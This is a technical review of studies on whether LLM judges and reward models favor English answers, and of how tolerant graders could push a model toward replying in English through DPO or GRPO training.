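s(English, English) = 6, s(Turkish, Turkish) = 7, s(Turkish, English) = 8.

The score shift is one point in favor of Turkish, but when a Turkish speaker asks the question, the judge gives the English answer 8 and the Turkish one 7. The flip rate is zero if every answer, good or bad, gains the same one point when the whole exchange is in Turkish, because the better of two answers still scores higher. Only a test of cross-language preference compares s(Turkish, English) with s(Turkish, Turkish), which is the comparison that matters for wrong-language replies.

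### English answers against 14 other languages

Zhou, Luo and colleagues measured cross-language preference with MMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that professional translators put into 14 languages: German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Hindi, Bengali, Indonesian, Arabic, Swahili and Yoruba. They kept 11,478 questions and, for each, paired the correct option with one wrong option. In the mixed-language test, one option was in English and the other in one of the 14 languages. They instructed the judge to answer "1" or "2", with no ties, and not to consider the language of the answers.

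The seven judges were GPT-5.1, two Qwen3 models, Llama-3.3-70B, Aya-Expanse-32B (a multilingual model from Cohere), Prometheus 2 8x7B and M-Prometheus-14B. All except GPT-5.1 judged every pair in both orders, so that any bias toward the first answer would cancel out.

One of the two answers is always wrong, so they never say the same thing. The study infers a preference from the judge's mistakes instead. Each question appears once with the correct answer in English and once with the correct answer in the other language. If the judge's accuracy is *A*ₑ in the first case and *A*ₒ in the second, its preference for English is

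P = Aₑ − Aₒ.

A judge that always picks the correct answer scores 100% in both cases, so P is 0. A judge that always picks English scores 100% when English is correct and 0% when it is wrong, so P is 1. In general, a judge picks English *A*ₑ of the time when it is correct and 1 − *A*ₒ of the time when it is wrong, which averages to (1 + P)/2. If a judge is right 90% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 70% when it is in Korean, P is 0.2 and the judge picks English in 60% of comparisons instead of the correct 50%.

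A knowledgeable judge can show little preference on this measure. If its average accuracy is *A*, then P can be at most 2(1 − *A*). A judge that is right 95% of the time can't score above 0.10, even if all its mistakes favor English. But the same judge might choose English every time when two answers are about equally good, as they often are in open-ended chat, so P probably understates how much language would matter in grading chat.

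When the question was in English, most judges favored the English answer, but this is weak evidence of how they treat wrong-language replies, because English was the expected language. When the question was in the other language, the judges split. Aya-Expanse almost always favored English, while M-Prometheus almost always favored the language of the question. Others fell in between, including Prometheus 2, whose preference depended on the language, although separate Korean tests by Son and colleagues had hinted that it leans toward English.

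"Almost always" here means that Aya-Expanse had a positive P for nearly all of the 14 languages, not that it chose English in nearly all comparisons. A positive P could mean that English won 52% of the comparisons or 95%. The paper plots the values of P but doesn't state how large they were.

A second calculation, which the team calls the answer effect, gives better evidence of a general lean toward English. It averages a judge's P on English questions with its P on Korean ones. A judge that simply prefers answers in the question's language might have a P of +0.2 on English questions and −0.2 on Korean ones, which average to zero. The team found mostly positive averages, so most of the judges leaned toward English by more than a preference for matching would explain. A judge with a positive average can still tend to choose the Korean answer to a Korean question, for example if its P is +0.3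 on English questions and −0.1 on Korean ones.

Poor reading of the other language can't produce the lean toward English by itself. The judge must also favor English when it is unsure. A judge that reads English but no Yoruba could still get every pair right by checking only the English answer, choosing it when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong, so its P would be zero.

### Does perplexity explain the preference?

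One candidate is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. For an answer of *n* tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ) ),

where p(*x*ᵢ) is the probability the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. Familiar wording has low perplexity. Earlier researchers had found that judges favor low-perplexity text, and models that learned mostly from English should usually find English more predictable. A preference for English might then be nothing more than a preference for familiar wording.

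To test this, Zhou, Luo and colleagues needed the perplexity of each answer under the judge's own model. An exam option can have high perplexity simply because the model would have phrased it differently. So they first had the model answer the question in its own words, then had GPT-4.1 rewrite both options in that style, and calculated perplexity only on the words that carried the answer. They also used GPT-5 to remove questions such as "Which of the following is true?", which nobody could answer without seeing the options.

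The strength of each verdict, *y*, is the log-probability of choosing answer 1 minus that of choosing answer 2. In the English–Chinese comparisons plotted for M-Prometheus, the correlation between *y* and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in the verdicts (the correlation squared). Even at the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus favored an English answer more strongly when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English.

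The team then fitted two equations to the verdicts, with *d* for the difference in log perplexity:

y = α₀ + α₁d

y = β₀ + β₁d + γ(language)

The second equation adds a constant for each language, which would be zero if perplexity explained everything. This equation fit better than the first. The improvement was greatest for languages with little online text, such as Yoruba, and much smaller for Chinese.

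We can be more confident that the improvement exists than about how large it is. The team acknowledges that its perplexity figures are noisy, partly because nobody checked GPT-4.1's rewritten answers by hand. A noisy measure of perplexity captures only part of its true effect, and the language constants can pick up some of the rest, which may make them look more important than they are.

### The same comparison in English and Chinese

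Yin studied flips using LLMBar, an English benchmark of 419 instructions, each with two answers and a label showing which follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1 Mini translated each item into Chinese, and separately into a mix of Chinese and English common in technical writing. Yin prompted the model to preserve every error, because a translation that fixed the worse answer would make the label wrong.

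Each of four judges compared the answers in all three versions and in both orders, giving six verdicts per item. A separate test of cross-language preference added two more. Across 419 items, this makes 13,408 judgments. The table gives percentages, and its second column shows how often a verdict changed when the two answers swapped places with everything in English.

| Judge | Flips, English to Chinese | Flips, order swapped in English | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese |
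|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 14.4 | 15.0 | 77.9 | 71.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.2 | 13.6 | 78.5 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.1 | 10.3 | 87.5 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.1 | 9.3 | 89.5 | 86.5 |

The mixed-language version gave similar flip rates, from 10.7% to 12.9%. An automatic check flagged 19 items whose translations were much shorter than the originals or changed many numbers. Without those items, flip rates ranged from 9.1% to 13.8%.

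Translating a comparison changed the verdict about as often as swapping the order of the answers did, so many of these changes may just reflect how inconsistent judges are on close calls. The changes weren't all random, though, because the judges became less accurate. For GPT-4.1 Mini, 14.1% of verdicts changed between right and wrong, and accuracy fell by 6.2 points. About 10% of its verdicts therefore went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. Translation errors may account for some of that loss.

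Disagreement seems to be much greater across a wider set of languages and tasks. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models on five tasks in 25 languages and found an average agreement between languages of about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.3 corresponds to agreement in 65% of cases. On the same assumption, the English–Chinese flip rates in the table correspond to a kappa of 0.71 to 0.78. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ. However, English and Chinese both have plenty of training text, and Fu and Liu found the worst results in languages with little.

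Reward models' verdicts also change with the language. In *M-RewardBench* (2024), no evaluator's verdicts in other languages perfectly matched its English ones, and some evaluators varied much more across languages than others. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, a study of Finno-Ugric languages, reports that rankings reversed between languages even though the researchers generated the texts under identical conditions.

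None of these flips shows a preference for English, because when the whole comparison is in Chinese, the judge is choosing between two Chinese answers.

### English and Chinese versions of one answer

Yin's remaining test does compare languages directly. For each item, the judge saw the English version of the better answer next to its Chinese translation, in both orders, and could call a tie. Each figure is a percentage of a judge's 838 verdicts.

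| Judge | Tie | Chinese wins | English wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.3 | 15.0 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.6 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95.6 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

Yin concludes that the judges have no systematic preference for English, which the table supports for these four judges and this pair of languages. Only Claude Haiku and GPT-4.1 Mini clearly lean toward Chinese. Gemini's verdicts split about 36 to 26, which could easily be chance, and DeepSeek decided only about 21 pairs.

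The paper never states the language of the instruction, so it is unclear whether the Chinese wins are mistakes. A judge that chose the Chinese answer was right if the instruction was in Chinese, but rewarded a wrong-language reply if it was in English. Claude Haiku's 15% is therefore either a small sign that it accounts for the language of a reply or a small bias against English.

If the instruction was in only one of the two languages, one answer was in the wrong language, and the judges still rated the two as equal 82% to 98% of the time. They were following a rule in their prompt not to favor a language unless it was directly relevant. A developer who gave judges this rule in preference training would get almost no penalty for wrong-language replies and, with these four judges, almost no bonus for English.

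The Chinese answers were also machine translations, while the English ones were originals. Judges sometimes favor text because it was machine translated. Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4o human-written text next to a version that had been machine translated into another language and back. GPT-4o often chose the translated version, especially in languages with little online text. The effect was minimal in languages with a lot of online text, such as Chinese, so it probably explains few of the Chinese wins. It would be a more serious problem in a similar test with Swahili.

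### Scores for the same content in 23 languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues measured score shifts using prompts and replies from RewardBench and M-RewardBench, which together cover 23 languages. Evaluators scored each reply separately. The prompt was in the same language as the reply, and so were the grading instructions given to the LLM judges.

Four LLM judges scored the answers from 1 to 5. Four reward models scored them on their own scales, so the team standardized those scores before averaging them. The table shows the mean scores for nine of the 23 languages.

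| Language | LLM judges (1 to 5) | Reward models (standardized) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Turkish | 3.41 | 0.13 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The judges' average scores for each language span about half a point, with English near the bottom. Reward models give English the lowest average, largely because one of them, Skywork-Reward-LLaMA-3.1-8B, scored it far below every other language. Scores tended to be higher in languages with less text online, though Indonesian is a clear exception. For reward models, the rank correlation between score and amount of online text was −0.81. All eight evaluators gave significantly different scores to different languages, and so did two judges that the team tested later, GPT-4.1-mini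 and Qwen3-32B. Qwen's average scores on safety prompts differed by as much as 1.28 points between languages.

Differences this large matter when developers use a fixed cutoff. With the cutoff at the median of all scores, the share of replies that a reward model accepted differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. Skywork-Reward-LLaMA-3.1-8B, for example, gave −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian to a reply that accepted a loaded premise about free speech.

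That reply was bad, and so were most of the others, because the team scored only the rejected reply from each pair. An evaluator that reads Hebrew less well than English will miss more of a bad reply's faults in Hebrew and may score it higher for that reason alone. Good replies might lose points in Hebrew, because the evaluator would also miss some of their merits. Son and colleagues saw this pattern with their intact and scrambled reading-comprehension tests.

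Two other results in the paper also suggest this. Reward scores varied most in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, as we would expect if evaluators separated good replies from bad ones less sharply in those three languages. The reward model URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B picked the better chat reply 97% of the time in English but only 56% of the time in Hebrew, although the paper describes accuracy on pairs as uniformly high. Lower-resource languages may therefore get higher scores for poor replies but not for good ones.

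This would help explain why other researchers found the opposite. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which judges gave lower scores to text in languages with less data. In *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving* (2024), GPT-4 also scored a model's English replies lower after the model translated them into other languages. The translations may have been worse than the originals, since the model being trained produced them.

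Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest that evaluators score more generously when they are less certain. They measure uncertainty by the total surprise of a reply, which is the sum of −log p over its tokens. Unlike perplexity, this measure isn't divided by the number of tokens, because models split text in less familiar languages into more tokens and dividing would hide the extra surprise. Reward models did give higher scores to languages with more total surprise, but they may just be favoring replies with more tokens. For URM's underlying model, total surprise was 2.6 times as high for Hebrew as for English, while surprise per token was nearly the same (33.97 and 33.52), so almost all of the difference comes from the number of tokens. The per-token values are also implausibly high. A model that guessed at random among Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would average about 12, so there may be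 an error in the calculation.

The team found a similar association with other measures of uncertainty, such as how much a judge's repeated verdicts differed in meaning, so the evidence doesn't come only from token counts. Language still predicted scores after they controlled for total surprise, which, unlike perplexity, isn't divided by the number of tokens. This agrees with the finding in *Fairness or Fluency?* that perplexity doesn't account for everything.

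### When is a preference for English established?

Two judges appear in both the 14-language preference test and the 23-language scoring test, and their results on one are a poor guide to their results on the other. The mean scores below are taken across the four kinds of prompt that Zhou, Resck and colleagues used.

| Judge | Mean score for English content | Rank of English among 23 languages | Answer favored when the question is not in English |
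|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 3.84 | 23rd | English, for almost every language |
| M-Prometheus-14B | 2.92 | 4th | The question's language, for almost every language |

Aya-Expanse gave English content the lowest marks of any language, just below Polish, but favored English answers in direct comparisons. M-Prometheus did the reverse. The two tests used different texts and instructions, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither judge's scores predicted whether it would prefer English.

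The evidence of a preference for English is strongest for Aya-Expanse, when the question is in another language and the judge must choose between a right and a wrong answer. There is also good evidence that most of the other judges in that test generally favor English, but whether they prefer English answers to questions in another language depends on the judge and the language. M-Prometheus is good evidence that not all judges favor English. Its multilingual training may be the reason, though the study didn't test that.

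Yin's results are compatible with the preference that Zhou, Luo and colleagues found. The two studies share no judges, and Yin tested only Chinese, which has far more training text than Yoruba or Swahili. Yin also let judges call a tie. A judge that slightly prefers English would call a tie if it could, but choose English if it had to pick. Pairwise grading for preference training often requires a winner, so the forced choice may be closer to what happens there.

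Judges in both studies were instructed to disregard language. Neither study shows what a judge does with an ordinary prompt that doesn't mention language, as in the Hungarian case that Raju and colleagues reported. Without that instruction, a judge might favor English more, or might penalize answers that aren't in the question's language.

For reward models, a preference for English isn't established at all. The studies here that tested them kept prompt and reply in the same language. Their low scores for English might suggest that they would favor a Turkish reply over an English one, but that doesn't follow either. The difference that matters to a Turkish user has two parts:

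s(Turkish, English) − s(Turkish, Turkish) = [s(Turkish, English) − s(English, English)] + [s(English, English) − s(Turkish, Turkish)].

Zhou, Resck and colleagues measured the second bracket, which is about −0.67 on the standardized scale (−0.54 for English minus 0.13 for Turkish). The first bracket is the change in an English reply's score when the question switches from English to Turkish. It would be negative if the reward model penalized the mismatch, and positive if a Turkish question raised the score of any reply. If it were above 0.67, the English reply would win. The experiment always changed the language of the prompt along with that of the reply, but a model in training can change only the language of its reply. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test the warning by Zhou, Resck and colleagues that such a model could earn higher rewards just by shifting languages.

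## Why would a judge overlook the language of a reply?

An evaluator might overlook the language of a reply for four plausible reasons, and several can apply to the same evaluator. First, reward models learn from pairs of replies. If both replies in every pair are in the same language, the pairs carry no information about how much to penalize a reply in the wrong language. This is the only one of the four reasons that follows from mathematics alone. Second, a judge's instructions may fail to mention language. Third, an evaluator may notice the wrong language but give more weight to other qualities, such as detail. Fourth, it may compare the content of replies and mostly disregard their language.

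### Same-language pairs cannot teach a penalty

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If r(*x*, *a*) is the score of reply *a* to prompt *x*, the probability that a person prefers *a* to *b* is

P(a beats b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

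Now take any amount *c*(*x*, ℓ) that depends only on the prompt and on the language ℓ of the reply, and add it to every score. When *a* and *b* are both in language ℓ,

[r(x, a) + c(x, ℓ)] − [r(x, b) + c(x, ℓ)] = r(x, a) − r(x, b).

The added amount cancels, so the predicted probability doesn't change. A reward model that deducts three points from English replies to Turkish questions therefore fits such data exactly as well as one that adds three points.

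Suppose a Turkish question has four replies, two in Turkish and two in English. People have compared the Turkish replies with each other and the English replies with each other. Reward model B gives the same scores as reward model A, except that it deducts three points from each English reply.

| Reply to the Turkish question | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish, preferred | 2.0 | 2.0 |
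| Turkish, rejected | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| English, preferred | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| English, rejected | 0.5 | −2.5 |

Models A and B both give the preferred Turkish reply a 73% chance of beating the rejected one, and the preferred English reply an 88% chance, so no training pair can be used to distinguish them. But when the preferred English reply is compared with the preferred Turkish one, A gives the English reply a 62% chance of winning and B gives it 8%. Real datasets often contain even less evidence, because they may not include any English replies to Turkish questions.

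The derivation shows only that same-language pairs leave the penalty undetermined, not that it is zero. A reward model starts out as a language model, and its earlier training may supply a penalty. The model might also learn from English pairs that people dislike replies that ignore a request, and extend this to replies in the wrong language. The derivation also doesn't cover language mixing, because one Turkish reply can contain more stray English than another. This may partly explain why small reward models did fairly well on MM-Eval's inserted foreign words.

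DPO subtracts one reply's reward from the other's in the same way. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) relies on this to train models in several languages without collecting preferences in each. The policy generated 64 replies to each prompt, a reward model trained only on English preferences scored them, and the team paired the top reply with one about two standard deviations below the average. They argue that the reward model's scores need not be comparable across languages as long as it ranks replies consistently within each one. The results mostly support this: DPO on these pairs improved the larger of their two models, EuroLLM-9B, in 10 of 14 test settings. The reward model also picked the better reply 88.2% of the time on M-RewardBench, where both replies share a language. A bonus or penalty for English would not change that figure, or the choice of training pairs when all the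 replies to a prompt are in one language. It could change the pairs when the team trained on several languages together, so they checked that those pairs did not simply match a preferred English reply with a rejected one in another language.

For pairs whose replies were in different languages, the team also tested whether the prompt should be in the language of the preferred reply or the rejected one. Matching the preferred reply worked best. Matching the rejected reply, or choosing the prompt's language at random, lowered test scores in most languages, by up to 4.7 points in French. The tests measured task performance, not reply language, but the result suggests that mixed-language pairs teach a model something about which language to reply in for a given prompt.

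### What multilingual preference data contains

At least one team building a large open dataset told its annotators to penalize replies that were not in the expected language. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons collected at the chip company NVIDIA. The instruction was for the multilingual part, which has 8,063 comparisons in 13 languages and is about 30% Chinese. Two different models answered each prompt, and three to five people compared the answers.

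Under the guidelines, annotators rated clarity from 1 to 5 and deducted two points if the reply to a Chinese prompt was in English, but four if it was in Japanese. The deduction for English was smaller on the assumption that the user is fluent in English. A lower clarity rating was supposed to lower the overall helpfulness rating. If a prompt mixed two languages and didn't request one for the reply, either was acceptable.

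A reward model learns nothing from this rule unless some pairs contain replies in different languages. Some pairs probably do, because the 17 models that wrote the replies include Mistral Large 2, whose predecessor did poorly on the Language Confusion Benchmark, and small models from 2024, such as Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. The dataset is public, so anyone can count the mixed pairs with a language identifier.

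Even a reward model that learned this rule perfectly would sometimes prefer the English reply. Suppose an English answer to a Chinese question would score 5 for helpfulness if it were in Chinese, and scores 3 after the deduction. It still beats a Chinese answer that scores 2. If the Chinese answer also scores 3, the English answer wins if it is more accurate, because the guidelines rank correctness ahead of clarity. That is reasonable if the user reads English well, but otherwise the model is rewarding a useless reply.

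The other three parts of the dataset, about 32,400 comparisons, are in English. Their annotators skipped any task that required fluency in another language, so a reward model trained on those parts would get almost no examples of the problem.

Careful cleaning can also remove wrong-language replies from the data used to train a judge. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes 161,443 messages in 35 languages, most of them written by volunteers, who also ranked the replies. The volunteers could mark a message as being in the wrong language, and moderators reviewed the marked messages and could delete them. The team left deleted messages out of the training data, so pairs in which one reply is in the wrong language are probably rare. Deleting such replies is sensible if a model will be trained to imitate the rest, but a reward model needs training comparisons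 in which they rank lower.

The procedure in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces the Community Alignment dataset, may have a similar effect. Professional translators translated 1,146 English prompts into the other languages, and annotators in India worked in either Hindi or English, whichever they knew better. If the replies were also in the language each annotator worked in, no annotator compared replies in different languages.

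### Criteria that don't mention language

People and LLM judges often use criteria that a reply in the wrong language can meet. In *IndoPref* (2025), a dataset of Indonesian preferences, native speakers rated each reply's relevance and fluency. A good English reply to an Indonesian question is relevant and written in fluent English. Annotators for *CARE* (2025), a dataset about cultural knowledge, ranked replies by accuracy, relevance and level of detail. Their instructions were to score correct replies higher for more useful detail, which would favor a detailed English reply over a plainer one in the user's language. Native speakers would presumably still object to an unexpected English reply, but an LLM judge may not.

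Wang and colleagues prompted their LLM judges to assess whether a reply is accurate, relevant and "clear, coherent, and easy to understand", whether it follows instructions, and whether it has enough detail. The prompt has no equivalent of the penalty that the human annotators applied to replies in the wrong language. A judge could deduct marks for an English answer to a Turkish question under instruction following or clarity, but it would first have to infer that the user expected Turkish and then decide that the mismatch was a fault. These judges may have learned the penalty from examples, because Wang and colleagues trained them to reproduce the human scores. An ordinary language model with the same prompt would not have had that training.

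Some prompts give no criteria. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, compared six ways of prompting a model to score replies. The simplest prompt gives no scoring guidelines. The most detailed adds questions about quality that a model generates for each user request. Even then, the judge considers language only if one of those questions covers it or if it would have done so anyway.

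The omission is easy to document, but the claim that it causes judges to overlook language is a conjecture. The omission can't fully explain the Hungarian case, because the prompt named the language, and a judge that gives weight to instruction following should not need a separate rule about it.

### Credit for length and formatting

In the Hungarian case, the English answer was longer and had bulleted lists. Wang and colleagues measured how much length and formatting can offset a wrong answer. They did not test replies in the wrong language. They used RM-Bench, which tests reward models on pairs of replies, one correct and one containing an error, sometimes a single wrong word. Each reply comes in a short version, a long version, and a long version with headings, bold text and lists.

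The team trained one reward model on the English parts of HelpSteer3 and another on the multilingual part. The table shows the percentage of times each model chose a short correct reply over three versions of the incorrect one.

| Incorrect reply | English reward model | Multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Long | 59.8 | 78.3 |
| Long and formatted | 54.9 | 76.7 |

The two models were equally accurate when both replies were short. When the incorrect reply was long and formatted, the English model did little better than guessing, while the multilingual model's accuracy fell by only eight points. So for some reward models, length and formatting can nearly cancel out a factual error. An evaluator that treated the wrong language like a factual error would sometimes prefer the English reply because it was longer and more formatted.

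It is unknown whether judges penalize a reply in the wrong language more than a factual error. They could, because a whole reply in English is much easier to spot than one wrong word. But the English reward model is a particular concern, because it gives the most credit for length and its training data has almost no examples of wrong-language replies.

### Judging content apart from language

Son and colleagues conjecture that much of the ability to judge does not depend on language. In their KUDGE experiments, they compared how well a model's results on Korean benchmarks and its score on RewardBench, which tests judging in English, predicted its ability to judge Korean answers. After they removed the effect of model size, only the RewardBench score predicted Korean judging. However, the statistics they report match a regression on only about eight models, and with so few, the overall fit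 is not significant at the usual 5% level.

Results for reward models are better evidence. FsfairX, trained only on English preferences, chose the better Korean answer in 90.2% of KUDGE's pairs, slightly ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 89.1%. In *M-RewardBench*, evaluators' English scores correlated at 0.92 with their average scores in 23 other languages. But the transfer is incomplete. Reward models' scores fell by more than 8% on average outside English, while LLM judges' scores fell by 3%. Among the ten best evaluators, the average drop was 6.2 points on chat and 2.3 on reasoning, where correctness matters more than wording.

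If an evaluator recognizes a good explanation equally well in English and Korean, it may do so by comparing meaning, and the language of the reply may have little influence on the score. This is still a conjecture, because none of these tests compared equally good replies in different languages. They show that judging skill transfers between languages, but not that evaluators ignore the language of a reply. An evaluator could compare meaning and still deduct points for the wrong language. The MM-Eval results are also evidence against reward models ignoring form altogether, though the models may penalize only broken text.

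### Experiments that could separate the causes

The four explanations predict different results when a judge evaluates answers to Turkish questions, with the same answer to each question given in Turkish, English and Finnish. Including Finnish would show whether the judge overlooks any wrong language or only English. Human translators would have to check that the three versions of each answer are equally good.

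| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence in the training pairs | Retrain a reward model with some mixed-language pairs added | A penalty appears, but not after adding the same number of same-language pairs |
| Criteria that don't mention language | Tell an LLM judge which language the user expects | A penalty appears or grows |
| Credit for other qualities | Add detail to the English answer in steps | Turkish wins when the content is equal, and English wins once it has enough extra detail |
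| Content judged apart from language | Score all three versions without extra instructions, then name the expected language | The scores are about equal both times |

Testing two additions to an LLM judge's prompt could help explain why it overlooks the language of a reply. One would only state that the user expects Turkish, and the other would also instruct the judge to penalize other languages. If the statement alone makes the judge penalize replies in other languages, the judge had failed to infer the expected language. If only the instruction does, the judge may have inferred the expected language but not treated the mismatch as a fault.

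Comparing the two reward models that Wang and colleagues trained would take less work than retraining one, so it makes a good first test. Both started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but only one was trained on judgments from annotators who penalized wrong-language replies. If only that model scores English answers to Chinese questions lower, the other probably overlooks language because its training data lacked evidence of the penalty, though the two training sets also differ in other ways. If neither model does, the multilingual data may contain too few pairs of replies in different languages, and adding more would show whether a reward model can learn the penalty at all.

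## How can a tolerant judge push a model toward English?

A judge can make a model answer in English more often without favoring English. It is enough for the judge to be indifferent to language, provided that the model's English answers score higher for other reasons, such as accuracy or detail. To see why, split the score of a reply to a Turkish question into two parts:

score = quality + b.

Quality covers everything except the choice of language, and *b* is an amount that the evaluator adds only to English replies. If *b* is negative, the evaluator penalizes English. If *b* is zero, it tolerates English, and if *b* is positive, it prefers English. The reward gap Δ is the mean score of the English replies minus the mean score of the expected-language replies to the same prompts, so

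Δ = (mean quality in English − mean quality in Turkish) + b.

Training responds to the total Δ, regardless of its source. If a model's English answers deserve a 7 for quality and its Turkish ones a 6, a tolerant judge scores the English answers one point higher. A judge that adds a point for English produces the same gap when the answers are equally good. The judges that called most of Yin's English and Chinese versions a tie could therefore still push a model toward English if its English answers are better.

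Many models do better work in English. She, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *MAPO*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on the same math problems in ten languages. It solved 76.0% of them in English and 44.0% in Bengali. The questions and answers were in the same language, so some of the difference may come from misreading the Bengali questions, which answering in English wouldn't fix.

The scores and shares of English in the worked examples that follow are illustrations, not measurements of any model.

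### The optimum with a KL penalty

Developers usually limit how far preference training can move a policy. They maximize the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, normally the model as it was before this training. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give the policy that maximizes this objective:

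π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Here r(*x*, *y*) is the score of reply *y* to prompt *x*, and Z(*x*) rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The new probability of a reply is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β).

Now make a simplifying assumption: all English replies to a prompt get one score, and all Turkish replies get another. Every English reply then gains the same factor over every Turkish one, and

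new odds of English = old odds of English × exp(Δ/β).

Suppose the model starts by answering 5% of Turkish questions in English, with Δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1. The odds of an English reply are then 5/95, or 0.053. Multiplying them by exp(Δ/β) = exp(2), or 7.39, gives new odds of 0.389, which means that 28% of replies are in English. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.2 means that an English reply beats a Turkish one only 55% of the time.

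If there is no gap, the factor is exp(0) = 1, and the share of English stays at 5%. The share also stays the same if the judge raises its score for every reply to a Turkish question by the same amount, because adding an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the optimum, as Rafailov and colleagues show.

The choice of β matters as much as the gap. She and colleagues used 0.1. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) used 0.5 for DPO and 0.01 for RLOO, a method that scores fresh replies during training. The table shows the percentage of English at the optimum, starting from 5%.

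| β | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0.02 | Δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 28.0 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 28.0 | almost 100 |

Only the ratio Δ/β matters, so we can learn little from one project's β about another project whose evaluator uses a different scale. A training run may also stop well before it reaches the optimum.

### When scores vary within a language

Real replies in the same language do not all get the same score. Without the simplifying assumption, the factor that multiplies the odds is

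(mean of exp(r/β) over English replies) / (mean of exp(r/β) over Turkish replies),

where both means use the reference policy's probabilities. This can be much smaller than exp(Δ/β). Take a grader that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose a model is right 76% of the time in English and 44% in Bengali on a given Bengali question. The gap is 0.32, and with β = 0.1 the simple formula would raise the share of English from 5% to 56%. The exact factor is only about 76/44, or 1.7, which raises it to 8%. The policy can earn most of the available reward by giving its correct Bengali answers more often, so it has much less to gain from switching to English.

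A tolerant grader would cause the most drift toward English on questions that the model can hardly answer in the user's language. If the model is right 40% of the time in English and 1% in Bengali, an English reply is about 40 times as likely to be rewarded, and the share of English replies rises from 5% to 68%.

The share of English replies can also change when the two languages have equal average scores. Because exp(r/β) rises steeply, the highest-scoring replies get the most weight, and a language whose scores vary more has more of them. Suppose scores in both languages are normally distributed with the same mean, but with a standard deviation of 0.15 in English and 0.10 in Turkish. With β = 0.1, English rises from 5% to 9% of replies even though Δ is zero. In the 23-language test, reward models' scores varied most in English, at least for poor replies.

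### A GRPO group of eight

GRPO does not train on the raw scores. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, each reply to a prompt gets an advantage,

A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and the training algorithm applies it to every token of the reply. A positive advantage makes those tokens more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable.

Suppose the policy writes eight replies to a Turkish question. Six are in Turkish and score 0.5, and two are in English and score 0.7. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.0866, so each Turkish reply gets a normalized score of −0.05/0.0866 = −0.58 and each English reply gets 0.15/0.0866 = +1.73. Training then makes each Turkish reply less likely, even if all six are good.

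If the English replies score only 0.52, the mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.00866. The advantages are again −0.58 and +1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap, so when nothing else varies, a gap of 0.02 pushes the model toward English as strongly as a gap of 0.2.

Replies usually differ in something besides language. In this example, the six Turkish replies score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the two English replies score 0.1 below and 0.1 above the English mean. The table shows the average advantage of the two English replies.

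| Reward gap | Nothing else varies | Quality varies too |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| 0.02 | +1.73 | +0.12 |

When scores vary realistically, the small gap has little effect. It matters most when a grader gives nearly all the replies the same score, which can happen often. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) trained a model for English and eight Indian languages at the company Gnani.AI. In one of their training environments, the standard deviation of scores was below 0.05 in 44% of groups. To avoid amplifying trivial differences, they divided by at least 0.05. In the example where English replies score 0.52 and nothing else varies, that rule would cut the advantages to −0.1 and +0.3.

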